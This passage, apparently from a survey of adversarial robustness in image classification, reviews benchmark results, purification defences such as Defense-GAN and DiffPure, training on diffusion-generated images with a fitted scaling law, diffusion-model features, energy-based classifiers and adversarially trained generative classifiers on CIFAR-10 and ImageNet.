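In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand attacks than to label ordinary images. A boundary that stays clear of every permitted perturbation can be far more complicated than one that only separates the images.

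The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. In late 2020, RobustBench listed that network's accuracy under AutoAttack as 44.0%, two points below the original figure. In the same ranking, an ordinary network scored 0%, and four newer defences scored less than 2%.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leading entries as of July 2026:

| Test | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
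| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All four come from Amini and colleagues (2024), whose MeanSparse method suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. This may also block gradients, so these entries should be tested with attacks designed for them. But even if MeanSparse contributed nothing, the best CIFAR-10 result would barely change, because Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had already reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

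The current leader on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.3% robust accuracy, close to the 75.7% of Chen and colleagues' full diffusion system, and has higher clean accuracy. The diffusion system still has the advantage of resisting both L-infinity and L2 attacks by itself, whereas the two CIFAR-10 rows above are different networks.

On ImageNet, the ranking may understate what adversarial training can do. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, for a billion-parameter network trained on more than a billion captioned web images. Most of these images have no class label, so the network learned to match each image to its caption while the attacker perturbed the image to break the match.

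To make this computationally feasible, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on small images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short period on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a trial with a smaller network, halving the width and height of the images cut the computation by 75% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. The large network trained only against L-infinity attacks, yet it beat earlier L-infinity-trained networks by about 14 points against L2 attacks. Protection can therefore carry over to another norm, though the training does not guarantee it.

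### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report how accurate the network is without an attack, but not how accurate an ordinary network of the same design would be. Bunzel made this comparison for 184 networks. Without an attack, the networks made robust to L-infinity attacks were on average less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The leading network for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.2 points more accurate than its counterpart.

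These gaps are approximate. For about half of the networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a related design instead. For example, Bunzel compared the L2 leader with a smaller network. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity were trained on additional data. An ordinary network would probably benefit from the same data, so robustness may reduce accuracy by more than these gaps show.

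The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues gives us reason to expect some loss of this kind, because its most accurate features are also fragile. We can't tell from the averages how much of the loss is unavoidable, but some of it disappears when the network has more data.

### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Purification is one way to use a generative model without building a generative classifier. The system replaces the input with a nearby image that has high probability under the generative model, and an ordinary discriminative classifier labels the result.

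Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed in 2018, does this with a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short code z into an image. For an input x, the defence searches for

z* = the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²,

and passes G(z*) to the classifier. The search resembles the one in Analysis by Synthesis, but Defense-GAN has one generator for all the digits, and the reconstruction error plays no part in choosing the label.

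Purification can correct some mistakes completely. With the earlier tilted boundary, whose weights are (1, 10), an attacker can change the label of the input (1, 0) by moving it to just past (0.99, −0.10). Real inputs always have a second coordinate of zero, so a good purifier moves the input back to (0.99, 0), and the classifier labels it correctly. The boundary is still tilted, but the attacker can no longer cross it by changing the second coordinate.

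Purification doesn't help with the adversarial examples that Gilmer and colleagues found on the concentric spheres. A perfect purifier would move any input to the nearest point on either sphere, but these examples are already on the correct sphere, so it would leave them unchanged and the classifier would still get them wrong. A purifier can only undo changes that take an input off the data manifold, so it can't fix the classifier's errors on the manifold.

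Athalye and colleagues found that Defense-GAN has this problem. They constructed images that the generator can produce exactly and that look like the original digit, but that the classifier mislabels. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged. The actual search alters it slightly, which happened to help the defence, and their attack on the complete system succeeded only 45% of the time.

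DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), adds a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the input instead of searching, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The noise should be strong enough to mask the attacker's perturbation but weak enough that the model can still restore the image.

Nie and colleagues reported 71.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks for their purification defence. Chen and colleagues attacked it with exact gradients and reduced this to 44.5%, about the same as the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack. Exact gradients through a long chain of denoising steps need a great deal of memory, so the first evaluation used an approximation, which weakened the attack and made the defence look more robust than it was.

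Randomness can also make a purifier look more robust than it is. Suppose an attacked image gets past a random purifier on one attempt in ten. A test that submits each image once will usually count this one as a success for the defence, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Huang and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have exploited purifiers' reliance on randomness, and that purification makes each classification much slower.

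In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis and colleagues dispute that a diffusion model used as a purifier returns an attacked image to the data manifold. They argue that an attacker who follows gradients through the whole system is in effect attacking the diffusion model, and can make it produce an adversarial image.

The rule against randomness and optimisation loops keeps purifiers of this kind out of the RobustBench ranking. RobustBench acknowledges that a defence can break the rule and still be robust if it has a provable guarantee. Purifiers used as the first stage of randomized smoothing, such as DensePure, have such a guarantee.

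### Training on generated images

A generative model can instead supply extra training data for the classifier. Adversarial training needs a lot of data. If it runs for long on a small training set, robust accuracy on new images starts to fall even though the training loss is still improving, which researchers call robust overfitting. According to Huang and colleagues, the most effective remedy so far is a method that Zekai Wang and colleagues published in 2023. It involves training a diffusion model on the original training images, generating millions of new ones and adding them to the data used for adversarial training.

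The table gives CIFAR-10 results that Huang and colleagues collected. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. WideResNets are ResNets with more channels per layer, and ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer.

| Synthetic images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
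| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.4% | 71.3% |

The rows also differ in network and training length, so the images don't account for the whole improvement. But longer training alone seems to help little, since doubling the number of epochs with one million images raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so part of the apparent trade-off between them was due to a shortage of data. The reason generated images help is less obvious, since the diffusion model was trained only on the original training set. Presumably it generalises from those images in a way that adversarial training alone does not, and the classifier learns this from the generated images. If so, the classifier benefits from a model of what each class looks like, even though it never computes a density.

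Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and varied the quality of the images by changing the generator and its number of denoising steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. They then fitted the loss under attack as

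L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^b / D^β + E(1 + FID)^e,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third remains however large both become, and only better images can reduce it, down to a floor of E.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the fit to choose an efficient combination of network size and data. With the same computation as the previous best method, they gained about one percentage point of robust accuracy using a network a third of the size. Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy, and training it took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

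The same fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The exact figure is not very reliable, because it extrapolates about a billionfold beyond the largest run. But the extrapolation suggests that larger versions of the same method will not solve the problem.

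They then showed people some of the images that had fooled their best network, and found that about a tenth of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. One image of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to them. Such an image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because its true class has arguably changed. If this small study is right, people would also score about 90% on the test, and the current 75.3% would be about 15 points below human performance.

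Researchers disagree about why training on synthetic images improves robustness. In the scaling law, the images' realism is an important factor, and better generators gave better results. Huang and colleagues suspect that realism may not be the main factor, citing evidence that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that training on synthetic images concentrates the information a network uses for classification into fewer directions of its feature space.

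### Using a diffusion model's features

A diffusion model also computes internal features while it removes noise, and *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* uses these features directly for classification. It adds a fixed level of noise to an image, runs the image through a frozen diffusion model trained without labels, and trains a classifier on the activations of one block. Training takes little compute because the classifier is only a linear layer or a single attention layer.

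The level of noise largely determines how robust the result appears. With an attention layer on CIFAR-10, raising the noise from step 10 of the diffusion process to step 30 and then step 90 reduced clean accuracy from 88% to 85% and then 73%. Accuracy under a 20-step projected gradient attack rose from 2% to 25% and then 39%. The best linear classifier in the same comparison had 49% accuracy under attack and 72% clean accuracy.

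These classifiers draw fresh noise at test time, and the standard attacks did not handle it properly. One classifier was 56% accurate under AutoAttack but 44% accurate under APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that is one of AutoAttack's four attacks. A collection of attacks should do at least as well as any one of them, so the 56% must be too high. Huang and colleagues re-tested another of the classifiers, which had a reported accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 17.3% when they averaged the gradient over the random noise.

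Huang and colleagues conclude that the features are only mildly robust, but can still help in training an ordinary classifier. They add a second goal to adversarial training:

1. Attack a training image to produce a perturbed version, as usual.
2. Run the perturbed version through the classifier and record its internal features.
3. Add a little noise to the unperturbed image and record the diffusion model's features for it.
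4. Map the classifier's features into the diffusion model's feature space with a small extra network, and reward the classifier when the two point in similar directions.

The classifier learns to represent an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original. The diffusion model and the extra network are used only in training, so classification takes no longer than before. On CIFAR-10, the method adds about 4% to the training time.

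| Test and network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy, without → with diffusion features | Robust accuracy, without → with diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4% → 95.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4% → 76.3% | 54.3% → 56.4% |

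On CIFAR-10, the features help most when there are no synthetic images. The features and the synthetic images may therefore supply some of the same information, although the features still help a little when there are 50 million synthetic images.

One control experiment comes close to isolating the effect of generative training. It used an encoder with the same architecture as the diffusion model's, but trained to predict labels from noisy images instead of removing the noise. The classifier's robust accuracy was 62.6% with this encoder's features as the target, 63.4% with no target features, and 64.1% with the real diffusion model's features. Both encoders had the same architecture and noisy inputs, so the 1.5-point difference between them comes from what they had learned to do.

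Huang and colleagues also tried features from three other large networks trained without class labels, and each time adversarial training collapsed within a few epochs. One of the three, a masked autoencoder, had learned to fill in missing parts of images, so learning to reconstruct images is not enough to make features useful here. They attribute the difference to denoising. Generative training on noisy images seems to be what helps, but the gain is small compared with that from adversarial training itself.

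### Robust classifiers can generate images

Adversarial training also lets a discriminative classifier generate images, which one would expect only of a generative model. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues generated images using only an adversarially trained network. They fitted a Gaussian to the training images of a class and sampled a blurry starting image from it. They then ran projected gradient descent to raise the network's score for that class, with a perturbation budget large enough to change the image completely. The result was a recognisable picture of the class.

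The same procedure on an ordinary network mostly produces noise that the network confidently labels as the target class. Adversarial training stops the score from responding strongly to small, meaningless changes, so the attacker has to add something that looks like the class. This may also be why Bartoldson and colleagues found that people relabelled so many attacked images. They cite work showing that adversarial images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily.

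Santurkar and colleagues trained a network only to predict labels under attack, and it could still generate convincing images. This ability is therefore not good evidence that a classifier has learned a density for each class.

### Reading a density from a classifier's scores

A network's scores can nevertheless define a density. An ordinary classifier gives each label y a score f_y(x), called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

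p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like One*, use the same logits to define a joint density of images and labels:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, so that p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z.

Z is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. Calculating it would take far too much computation, but it is the same for every image and label. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the ordinary formula for p(y|x), so the predicted labels do not change. Such a model is called energy-based because its density is proportional to the exponential of minus a score called the energy.

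Ordinary training barely constrains this density. Suppose one image has logits of 3 and 1 for two classes, and another has 103 and 101. The classifier gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88% in both cases, but the second image has a density e¹⁰⁰ times as high. The loss for predicting labels depends only on the difference between the logits, not their overall level, which means that many different densities can share one decision boundary.

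Grathwohl and colleagues train the level as well, by maximising log p(x) + log p(y|x). Write s(x) for log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)). The gradient of log p(x) with respect to the network's parameters is then

gradient of s at the real image − average gradient of s over images sampled from the model.

Training therefore raises the density the model assigns to real images and lowers the density it assigns to its own samples. Sampling starts from noise or an earlier sample and repeatedly moves the image towards higher density, adding a little random noise at each step.

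The energy-based method is similar to adversarial training, since both follow the network's own gradients to construct inputs and then train the network on them. Adversarial training keeps each constructed input within the budget around a real image and gives it that image's label, but the energy-based method lets the input end up anywhere and needs no label.

The result is JEM, a version of which Golan and colleagues compared with human judgements. Grathwohl and colleagues did not train JEM against attacks, but it was harder to fool than an ordinary network under both L-infinity and L2 attacks. It became more robust still when they first moved each input a few steps towards higher density under the model, using the classifier itself to purify the input. The same caution applies as with DiffPure, because these steps are random and hard to differentiate through.

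### Training a generative classifier against attacks

In most comparisons in this field, the discriminative network has had adversarial training and the generative one has not, so the networks differ in both type and training. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, gave both kinds adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The generative classifier has one small network per class, and together these networks are about the size of the discriminative baseline, a ResNet-50. The network for class k produces a score d_k(x), which Yin interprets as the logarithm of p(x|k) up to a constant.

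Each network learns to tell real images of its own class from attacked images of the other nine. With D_k(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−d_k(x))), training maximises

E over class k [ log D_k(x) ] + E over other classes [ min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of log(1 − D_k(x + δ)) ].

The attacker changes an image of another class, such as a dog, to make the cat network accept it, and the cat network learns to reject the changed image. To classify an image, the system picks the class with the highest score. In principle, each score needs its own correction for the unknown constant in the density, but fitting these corrections changed test accuracy by only 0.03 points.

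| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (L2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, adversarially trained | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Discriminative, adversarially trained | 90.8% | 70.2% |

An ordinary network in the 2020 RobustBench ranking had 0% accuracy under attack at this budget. Adversarial training therefore adds around 70 points, while the choice between a generative and a discriminative classifier makes a difference of about two. The generative classifier did better by a wider margin at larger test budgets, even though its training budget was only 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the baseline. It also generated more realistic images, with an FID of 50 compared with 62.

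The two-point lead is less certain than the similarity between the two results. Both figures come from projected gradient attacks, and AutoAttack lowers the baseline to 69.2%. For the generative classifier, Yin used an attack that raises the score of each wrong class in turn and keeps the perturbation that produces the highest score. This attack is not designed to lower the score of the true class, so an attack on the difference between the two scores might succeed more often. An earlier classifier of this type turned out to be much weaker than it first appeared.

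It is also doubtful how generative this classifier is. If the attacker's budget were zero, the best possible score for class k would be

d_k(x) = log [ p(x|k) / p(x|other classes) ],

which is a ratio of densities rather than a density. Ranking the classes by this ratio gives the same label as ranking them by p(y|x), so with no attack in training, the method reduces to ten discriminative classifiers. The attack makes the score more like a density, because the network must also give low scores to the perturbed images around the other classes. But it still learns about cats by contrasting them with the other nine classes. A cleaner test would fit a density to each class separately, add protection against attacks without using the other classes, and compare the result with a discriminative network of the same size.
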